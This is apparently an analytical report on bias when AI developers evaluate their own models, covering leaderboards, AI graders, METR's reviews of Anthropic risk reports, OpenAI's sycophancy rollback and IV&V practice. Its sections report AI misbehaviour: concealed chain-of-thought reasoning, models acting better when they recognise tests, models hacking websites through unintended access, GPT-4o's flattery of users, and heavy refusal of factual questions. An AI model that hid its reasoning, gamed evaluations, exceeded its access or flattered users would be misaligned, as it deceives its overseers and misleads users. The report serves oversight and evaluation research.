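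LMArena added that the excess fades as new visitors vote. If the rating keeps the original votes, half of the excess remains once there are as many new votes as original ones, and a tenth remains once there are nine times as many. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. It also said that any developer could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model was a good thing. The last point is fair when the versions really differ, as the two versions of the larger model may have.

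Both sides had a stake in this argument. LMArena was judging its own leaderboard, and several of its critics disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete there. Even if LMArena's figure of 11 points is right, that could move a model up a place or two, since four models fell within a 17-point gap in the critics' experiment.

The paper's often-quoted figure of 112% measures improvement on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions drawn from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model, with none, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Chatbot Arena, and compared each copy's ArenaHard answers with those of a Llama model. The copy with no Arena examples won 23.5% of the time and the copy with the most won 49.9%, an increase of 26.4 percentage points, or 112% of the starting figure.

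The 112% is a relative gain from training on data that resembles the test, not a gain from private testing or a gain in leaderboard points. LMArena also pointed out that an AI model, not human voters, graded the answers. The experiment is still useful because it shows that the training made the model much better at ArenaHard but no better at answering general questions. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. Private testing may contribute to such ArenaHard gains indirectly, because each extra version collects more of the visitors' questions.

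### Leaving out the hard cases

An edge case is a rare or unusual input or situation in which a system may fail. Suppose a developer tests a customer-service model on 10,000 requests. In 200 of them, the customer switches language halfway through, which the developer already knows is hard. The model fails on 40% of those requests and 1% of the other 9,800.

The product fails 80 of the 200 mixed-language tests and 98 of the other 9,800, so its failure rate is 1.78%. Someone on the team then points out that the company only advertises the product in English, so the team declares mixed-language requests out of scope and recalculates. The remaining tests have a failure rate of 1%. No individual result has changed, but removing 2% of the tests has cut the published failure rate by more than two-fifths.

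The team may be right to exclude the mixed-language requests. If the product passes all of them to a human, including them would make the model look worse than customers will find it. A useful check is to ask whether anyone would have questioned the scope if the model had handled these requests well. Probably no one would have, since nobody looks for reasons to remove 200 easy passes. Readers can judge the exclusion for themselves if the report gives both rates and the reason for it, but "1.0%" alone doesn't show them that anything was excluded.

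The 1.78% also depends on the developer's decision to make 2% of the tests the hard kind. If real customers switch languages in 10% of requests, the model will fail 4.9% of the time in use. A team that had only ever used the model in English might not have thought to test mixed-language requests, and might have reported 1.0% without excluding anything.

Teams also drop tasks to save money. The full version of SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and running an agent on all of them can cost thousands of dollars per model. Using fewer is sensible, but if a team doesn't report which ones it used, readers can't tell whether the hard ones are among them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses the term "silent subsetting" for running part of a benchmark and reporting the result as if it covered the whole.

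### When a model grades its relatives

Many tests, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no answer key. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use another AI model to grade the answers. If the grader comes from the same developer as the model under test, it may score that model's answers higher than equally good answers from other models.

A grader's bias towards its own developer's model is hard to measure, because a grader that prefers that model may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate bias from correct preference, using four families of freely available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A grader from each family compared answers from every pair of families, for a total of 9,312 judgements, and no grader judged answers it had written itself.

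The Qwen and Yi graders each favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 percentage points, but the obvious comparison made Qwen's grader look heavily biased and Yi's almost neutral. That comparison measured how much more a grader liked its own family's answers than everyone else's, and Qwen's gap was 16 points. It was misleading because Qwen's answers were the best of the four, which widened the gap, and Yi's were the worst, which hid its grader's bias. The researchers therefore kept the answers the same and changed the grader. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi grader and 42.1% from the others.

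Gemma's grader favoured its own family by 8.4 points, Llama's grader favoured its own by 3.4, and the average for all four graders was 6.7. For comparison, neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard with an AI grader, are typically about one point apart. Taking human opinions of the answers into account did not reduce the effect, though the humans often disagreed with each other.

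Familiarity may explain much of a grading model's favouritism toward answers from its own family. Language models predict the next fragment of text, and each fragment of an answer from the grader's own family was about twice as predictable to the grader as one from another family. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for predictability, the estimated effect shrank by 61%. They treat this as a correlation, not proof of cause. The result is still suggestive because a grading model has no financial or social stake in the outcome. Experiments on people have struggled to separate familiarity from taking a side, but here something like familiarity seems to produce favouritism without such a stake.

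Other studies disagree about which models do this:

- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that grade descriptions of images. All of them favoured their own output, Gemini 2.5 Pro rather strongly and GPT-4o only a little.
- *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but a small Llama model marked its own answers down. Llama and Mistral graders did not favour their relatives either.
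- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports small preferences of 3.8 and 2.6 points for Gemma and Llama graders. The Qwen grader was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other graders were, the opposite of what Awuni and colleagues found.
- In *UDA* (2025), graders' ratings of their own answers on ArenaHard ranged from 38% below to 90% above what other graders gave.

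A developer therefore can't know whether its grader is lenient or fair without measuring. Most of the graders in these studies are at least a generation behind the models that developers now use, so the exact figures may not carry over.

Favouritism matters most when a developer compares its model with a rival's. If Anthropic used a Claude model to compare two other Claude models, any preference for Claude would help both and should largely cancel out. But a preference of a few points can decide a close comparison between rivals, and most comparisons are close. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 60 improvements that researchers had reported on AI-graded benchmarks. The median improvement was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, roughly the size of the measurement error.

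Grading for safety is a different task because the grader must detect dangerous or dishonest behaviour. These studies measured which answers graders preferred, so they don't show whether a grader overlooks such behaviour in related models. A grader could overlook it without any favouritism if it and the model it grades had learned from the same data that the behaviour was normal.

AI graders also have weaknesses other than favouritism. When Awuni and colleagues showed their graders the same two answers in the opposite order, the graders changed their verdict 55.4% of the time. An outside developer's model would not necessarily be more consistent.

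### What developers leave unpublished

The effects described so far come from experiments or arithmetic. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers publish. It compares 186 reports that developers issued with their models to 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers and 20 were mixed. It looks for seven subjects: bias, offensive or sensitive content, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

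Each report got a score for each subject. A zero meant the report contained nothing on the subject, and a one meant a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. A two meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and a three meant enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties averaged 2.64, with third parties scoring higher in all seven subjects.

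Part of this gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party papers by subject, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias evaluation in detail. A developer's report has to cover everything about a model, and it scored zero on any subject it left out. The scores also measure detail rather than accuracy, so a careful evaluation summarized in one line would score badly. To judge whether the evaluations were sound, someone has to examine the evidence itself, as outside reviewers of risk reports do. The comparison also left out joint work with testers such as METR on dangers like biological weapons, which developers may give more attention.

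The changes over time are harder to explain this way, because a company that used to publish a result evidently knows how to produce it. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias evaluations well for its early models, including the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One company employee said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". The same employee said that a company's evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, and that "companies don't want to make themselves look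 bad". Offensive content, by contrast, received a lot of attention, which interviewees attributed partly to companies' fear for their reputations.

These accounts are consistent with the idea that a developer's stake in the results influences what it measures and reports. But ten anonymous interviews cannot show how common this is, and some interviewees gave more ordinary reasons, such as having too few staff or no good way to measure something.

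Developers are also selective about the capabilities they advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks mentioned, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular benchmark, a test based on a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

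In 36 cases, a developer tested its own model on a benchmark that the developer had helped create. More than half of these benchmarks dated from 2025. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test, while others presented it as evidence of "reasoning" or something else.

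There are good reasons for much of this variety. The 11 developers' products include image and video generators as well as chatbots, and these need different tests. Benchmarks no longer distinguish well between models that all score close to 100%, and a company that builds a new kind of agent may have to write the first test for it. Announcements are also advertisements, and Baack and colleagues left out of their study the more technical documents in which developers usually put their safety results. The 63.2% therefore shows how hard it is to compare models from their announcements, but not how many poor results the developers withheld.

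Readers can rarely tell from the public record why a score is missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions. The developers may never have run the test, or they may have run it and disliked the result, and nothing they published shows which.

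When developers do compare themselves with rivals, they often use scores that someone else obtained. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Twenty-two copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, and eight reran all the models under one set-up. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, because a developer may be unable to run a rival's model. But the developer may then be comparing its own model, on a set-up it has spent months adjusting, with a rival's score from a set-up it knows little about. Comparison studies by people with no model of their own in the contest avoid this imbalance.

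Outsiders seldom publish a second score for comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. This suggests that a single score depends heavily on the choices of whoever produced it, though it doesn't show whether anyone was biased.

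### Omissions without a motive

Evaluators without a commercial stake in a system also leave out information. In the first study by Reuel and colleagues, release reports from non-profit developers and companies had the same average score, 0.56. If a commercial stake were the main reason for thin reporting, the non-profits should have scored higher, unless their smaller budgets cancelled out the advantage. *Evaluation Cards* found that where both a developer and a third party had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat a test and third parties gave only 16.6% of them.

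Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after they found two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon's reading, they still could not tell which score to believe. They then examined 12 well-known papers that introduce benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones with fixed questions. They scored each paper on whether it reported the exact version of the test, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost of running it and the types of failure. A paper that disclosed everything would score 1.

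The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. AgentBench scored highest of the agent papers at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA scored 0.20. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models, although an agent's high score means less if it took hundreds of tries. Yet Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements. Every zero was an omission, and they think the authors mostly left out details nobody had asked for.

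This was a pilot study with a single auditor, who made some borderline judgments, and the agent papers were assessed on one more category than the older ones. The papers introduce tests rather than advertise models, and several come from universities. They are good evidence that a truthful paper can leave readers unable to interpret its numbers, but not that a developer's stake is the cause.

Developers who forget details at random should leave out flattering and embarrassing ones about equally often, whereas those with a stake in the results should leave out more of the embarrassing ones. Developers of embedding models do tend to report scores from favourable prompts, with clear exceptions, and some of the subjects that large developers have dropped are ones their own staff call touchy. Neither finding is conclusive, because a favourable prompt may be the one that the model's users should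 choose, and a touchy subject may also be difficult to measure. A firmer test would compare everything a developer measured with what it published, but an outsider would need the developer's internal results to do this.

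## What do outside checks find in developers' own conclusions?

METR has come closest to comparing a developer's internal evidence with its published conclusions. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and has usually seen material that the public did not. Its reviews show whether a well-informed outsider agreed with the company and whether the company's evidence justified its conclusions.

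Anthropic appears so often here because it published long risk reports and let outside reviewers in. A company that did neither would have given outsiders far less to criticise. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but in that pilot METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. We can't infer how often developers reach wrong conclusions from a handful of cases, none of them picked at random.

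### Two reports on sabotage

Anthropic's first report of this kind assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. The company's announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible".

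In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. Anthropic had already fixed many others raised in earlier drafts of the review. The reviewers had read the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review and sample data from the alignment tests, and had received written answers to a checklist of assumptions.

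Anthropic made one correction only because METR asked a follow-up question. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so people or software reading its chain of thought would probably notice a plan to do harm. This argument is weaker if training has penalised the model for what it writes there, because the model may learn to omit incriminating reasoning and still act on it. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

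I see no sign of bad faith in that, since Anthropic itself did the checking that overturned its first answer. That answer was the convenient one, and Anthropic's stake in the result could explain why nobody had checked it sooner. But it could easily be an ordinary error, because if mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt the developer, half of them will be convenient by chance.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) saw nonpublic evidence, including the full report, which had five passages that the public version left out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

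METR's main objection was to the alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal misaligned behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. The designers' closeness to their models could have caused this, although any finite set of tests misses something. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore rested partly on events after the release, which a developer cannot know about when deciding whether to release a model.

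### A survey of 16 employees

A review that METR published in May 2026 covers another part of Anthropic's case for the same model, the claim that Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). The worry is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up dangerous work, including work on more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even its entry-level researchers.

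The crucial question in Anthropic's risk report was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic had tests for this, but the model scored too high on most of them for the results to rule it out. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's argument therefore rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 employees.

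Eleven of the 16 participants chose "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic sent direct messages to the five who answered differently, and later explained that these five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

This was wrong about one person. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, but "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one had not directly answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and dropped the point from a second version of its review, which it wrote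 in anticipation of the changes.

The survey's design matters more than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "below 50%", so an employee who put the chance at 0.1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Even sixteen such answers could not establish that the risk was *very* low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

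The survey's wording also leaned towards a reassuring answer. Participants read at the top that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" the company's next danger level for AI research. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so participants who were unsure could see which answer their employer expected. METR had also run experiments with software developers on how accurately people judge AI's effect on their own work, and was sceptical that they can do so.

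I think the most serious flaw is that Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. If two of the 11 people who first answered "unlikely" had also been thinking of a different threshold, nobody would have followed up to find out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five people it contacted hard, though METR saw only summaries of the exchanges.

A stake in the result better explains this case than the earlier ones, since the answer options, the wording and the follow-ups all favored the same conclusion. Familiarity may also have contributed, because people who already believed that the model couldn't replace a colleague would write a survey on that assumption. The team may have been in a hurry and had no better test ready, but nothing published shows this. The missing answer looks like an ordinary slip. Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence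 against itself. It had disclosed the five original answers in its system card, and it gave METR the questions and details of the follow-ups.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but its survey could have produced the same result even if Anthropic had been wrong.

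METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out *full* automation of research, but a model could still speed up AI progress enormously if it did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. The disagreement that followed in the autumn was about this kind of speed-up.

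### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low". It supports this with eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For the October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could test whether the argument holds together but had to take its facts on trust, so their review provides little evidence about whether those facts were right.

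One of those facts was how well Anthropic would notice trouble. Mowshowitz agreed with the "low" rating but was unconvinced by the company's reliance on monitoring. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The company also disclosed an 11-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) related to chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

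These look like ordinary errors, made worse by familiarity, since people seldom check a safeguard they believe is working. Anthropic's stake in the results doesn't explain them well, because the company gained nothing by missing the intrusions and it published both problems. In Mowshowitz's reading, the eight claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because it was unsure of them.

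### Had AI doubled the pace of research?

In the August report, Anthropic also had to say how much AI was speeding up its own research. The company's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that to meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

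Anthropic's public report said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had both the public and private versions, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

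Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2. But it would also have been accurate at 1.3, so readers could not tell that the company was so close to its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

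On the same day METR published a broader study of the company's pace, based on 11 weeks of access to staff and internal data. The summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
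| Trend in a combined benchmark score since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same trend with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The earlier pace is the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa points out that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The benchmark figures alone can't settle whether the true value is above or below two. METR also used other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers found most informative, so readers have to rely on the reviewers' judgement.

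The two sides may also have been answering different questions. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which paraphrases the public report, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's main figure compares the present pace with the past pace, whatever the cause, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. As a crude calculation, adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 makes AI's own contribution a factor of about 1.7, which is less than two. But the threshold Cotra describes uses the total pace and requires only that AI plausibly explain it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already.

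Anthropic had recently said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, the company announced in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic therefore didn't concede that the August wording was wrong. But its statement raises the question of what it expected in August, since an expectation would have been enough to meet the threshold then too.

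Anthropic's stake in the result could explain the August wording, because crossing a danger threshold is awkward for a company that wants to keep building AI. But rapid progress also impresses investors, and Anthropic gave METR the private wording that exposed the difference. Commercial secrecy justifies hiding technical details, but I find it hard to see what a rival could have learned from the admission that the factor might exceed two.

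Being close to the work seems to have helped the insiders here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. The insiders could see unreleased models, and including these raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Insiders' impressions of their own work were far less useful. According to Brinsa, staff in informal polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, and METR treated this as very loose evidence.

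### An update that OpenAI withdrew

Anthropic's outside reviewers mostly questioned its arguments for conclusions they accepted. OpenAI's best-documented misjudgement was its decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in late April 2025. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

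OpenAI published its own account that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The new version had done well on the company's standard tests and in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. It released the new version because the test results were good, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

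The numbers were probably accurate, but they measured the wrong thing. People often enjoy flattery, at least for a few days, so a sycophantic model can score well on user approval. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Because the new training signal and the A/B tests both relied on user approval, neither reliably penalized sycophancy.

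OpenAI's stake in the result may have contributed to the mistake, because what users like also keeps them coming back, which gives a company a strong incentive to trust a measure of it. Haste may also have contributed, since OpenAI could have delayed the update to investigate the testers' complaint, but its account doesn't describe a deadline. People also make this mistake without either pressure when they trust a precise number over a vague worry. Familiarity with the model helped OpenAI, because testers who knew how it normally behaved noticed a change, though they had no score to prove it. All this comes from the company's own description of its mistake, and no outside reviewer has published a comparison with the internal records.

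### Rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported mixed results from testing the other's models. If each company's stake had decided its results, it should have found the other's models worse. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better in most of its tests. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with simulated requests for dangerous help. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following the right instructions when a user's conflicted with the developer's, but that they resisted some attempts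 to break their safeguards less well than OpenAI's reasoning models did.

In one of its tests, OpenAI asked models factual questions without letting them look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements, while OpenAI's models answered more and got more wrong. Which behaviour is better depends on whether a user minds a refusal more than a mistake, so the choice of scoring rule could decide which company's models came out ahead.

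The exercise is encouraging evidence against the crudest form of bias, but it was a weak test of subtler forms. Each company knew the other was about to publish a verdict on it, which gave both a reason to be polite. Each also knew less about how to get normal behaviour from the other's models than from its own, which may explain some of the differences. Neither company reviewed the other's internal evidence, whereas METR did review Anthropic's. The exercise could therefore show how the models behaved in a rival's tests, but not whether their developers had drawn sound conclusions from their own tests.

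## What does software engineering show about testing one's own work?

Many programmers learn early that they should not test their own programs. Glenford Myers made the rule famous in his 1979 textbook, *The Art of Software Testing*, and the third edition (Myers, Sandler and Badgett, 2011) gives several reasons for it. Programmers know what the code is supposed to do, so they may not notice when it does something else. They would rather not find errors in it, and some fear how a boss or client would react. They also have to switch from building a program to trying to break it, which the textbook compares to stripping wallpaper you hung yourself.

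The last reason is that a programmer who misunderstands the specification, the document that sets out what the program must do, will probably carry the misunderstanding into her tests, whatever her motives. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders over £50, and the programmer takes this to include orders of exactly £50. She writes the code that way, then writes a test to check that a £50 order ships free. The test passes, and running it again would not reveal the mistake.

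Myers and his co-authors extended the rule to whole organisations. Companies judge project managers mainly on dates and costs, which are easier to measure than reliability, and thorough testing can delay a project and raise its cost. But the textbook still treats self-testing as having some value. The original programmer is the best person to fix a known error, and developers can help review specifications and code. A syllabus for software testers, *5.1.1 Independent Testing*, goes further, stating that independence does not replace familiarity and that developers can efficiently find many defects in their own code.

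### What testers leave out

Experiments support part of Myers's case. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments on how people with varying expertise test software. Testers mostly checked whether the functions described in the specification worked, and neglected what else the program might do. This is the positive test strategy from Wason's number puzzle. Experience and a fuller specification reduced the habit but did not remove it. A review, *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, puts the ratio at about four tests designed to show that a program works for every one that challenges it.

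In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) asked testers to talk aloud as they worked, and the results suggested that the testers got their ideas about what to test from the specification. Writing the tests before the code does not eliminate positive test bias, since *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD* (2013) describes the same shortage of challenging tests among people who worked that way. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of the research, reports that this kind of bias increases the number of defects in finished products.

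However, these experiments compared experts with novices and full specifications with thin ones, not authors with outsiders. An outsider who checks each function in the specification will leave the same gaps, so having a second person test the program helps only if that person tests differently.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared an author with outsiders, although all were AI models. A coding agent wrote three small services, such as a room-booking system, along with its own tests. Other agents then wrote tests without seeing the first agent's conversation or tests. Sion and April planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services, each subtle enough to pass a basic set of checks, and counted how many each agent's tests caught over five runs.

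| Who wrote the tests | What it worked from | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification and its own code | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh start | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh start | Specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh start | Specification first, then code | 95.4% |
| Another company's model | Specification first, then code | 85.1% |

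Every program the builder wrote was correct, so it had not misread anything. But it did not test some of the subtle points it had got right. For example, a customer who retries a payment should not pay twice, even after logging out and back in. The builder's code handled this properly, but its tests never caught a planted fault that broke the protection at each new login. A later programmer could have introduced the same fault without failing any of the tests.

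The advantage of a fresh start was narrow. The builder and the best verifier caught 34 of the 46 faults equally often, and on one of the three services they did not differ at all. The verifier also spent all its effort on testing and, unlike the builder, got a second chance after seeing some faulty versions that its first tests had missed, so some of the gain may come from extra work. Sion and April tried only one model from another company, and it may simply be a weaker tester. The builder had no shares or salary to protect, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of closeness to the work than about the effect of a financial stake.

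In another experiment, incorrect code misled AI models less when they had written it themselves. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) compares the tests that models wrote after seeing a correct program with those they wrote after seeing an incorrect one. The tests written after seeing incorrect code were less accurate, by 17.1 percentage points when the code came from elsewhere and by 8.5 when the model had written it. This is a reason for testers to read the specification before the code, whether or not they wrote the code.

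### Independent verification and validation

For software that could kill an astronaut, NASA goes beyond a check by a colleague who didn't write the code and uses independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification checks whether the software meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it meets users' needs. The reviewers also examine how the software behaves during faults and other abnormal events, according to NASA's software engineering handbook. Ordinary testers tend to give these conditions the least attention.

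IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines independence in software engineering. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) sets different requirements for different integrity levels. NASA's *IV&V Overview* explains the three kinds of independence, and an AI company's internal safety team has at most one of them.

| Independence | What it requires | Does an in-house AI safety team have it? |
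|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers assess the work with their own expertise, independently of the developer | Partly, if its members did not build or train the model |
| Managerial | A separate organisation is responsible, and it chooses what to check, how and when | No. The team may choose its tests, but it answers to the company's executives |
| Financial | An organisation independent of the developer controls the budget | No. The developer pays |

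Even the team's technical independence is easy to overestimate, because members who have never trained a model may still use the trainers' tools and share their assumptions about where it is likely to fail. Software engineers already recognise such compromises. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) distinguish "classical" IV&V, which has all three kinds of independence, from a "modified" form that gives up some managerial independence, and from "internal" and "embedded" forms.

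NASA's arrangement is not perfectly independent. A support directorate funds its independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme, so a project manager cannot cut the budget, but projects may also pay for services directly. In a study of the space shuttle's software, the National Academies warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce IV&V, even though large last-minute changes are a reason to do more of it.

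The checkers do find errors. Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997), in *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, examined reports of 695 errors that a contractor, Intermetrics, had found in software that updated the shuttle's settings on launch day. In components whose requirements and designs Intermetrics's checkers could examine from the start, they found 88% of the errors before the coding stage, compared with 25% in the other components. Neal and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting an error in a working system costs 100 times as much as correcting it at the requirements stage, and studies in which IV&V added 10% to 15% to the cost of development.

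The paper concluded that IV&V had saved money, but its data can't show this. The data include no actual costs and no ranking of the errors by severity, and nobody knows how many of the 695 errors the developers would have found themselves. One of the four authors also worked for Intermetrics.

NASA's IV&V facility later made a much bolder claim about its own value, reporting that $19 million of spending in 2006 had produced a benefit of $1.6 billion, a return of 83 to 1. *Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the calculation. The facility weighted each problem by how much more it would cost to fix in flight. Each of the 794 problems found at the requirements stage counted as 200, for instance. The facility divided the sum of the weights, 186,505, by the 2,239 problems it had found to get 83, then multiplied its budget by 83 to get the benefit.

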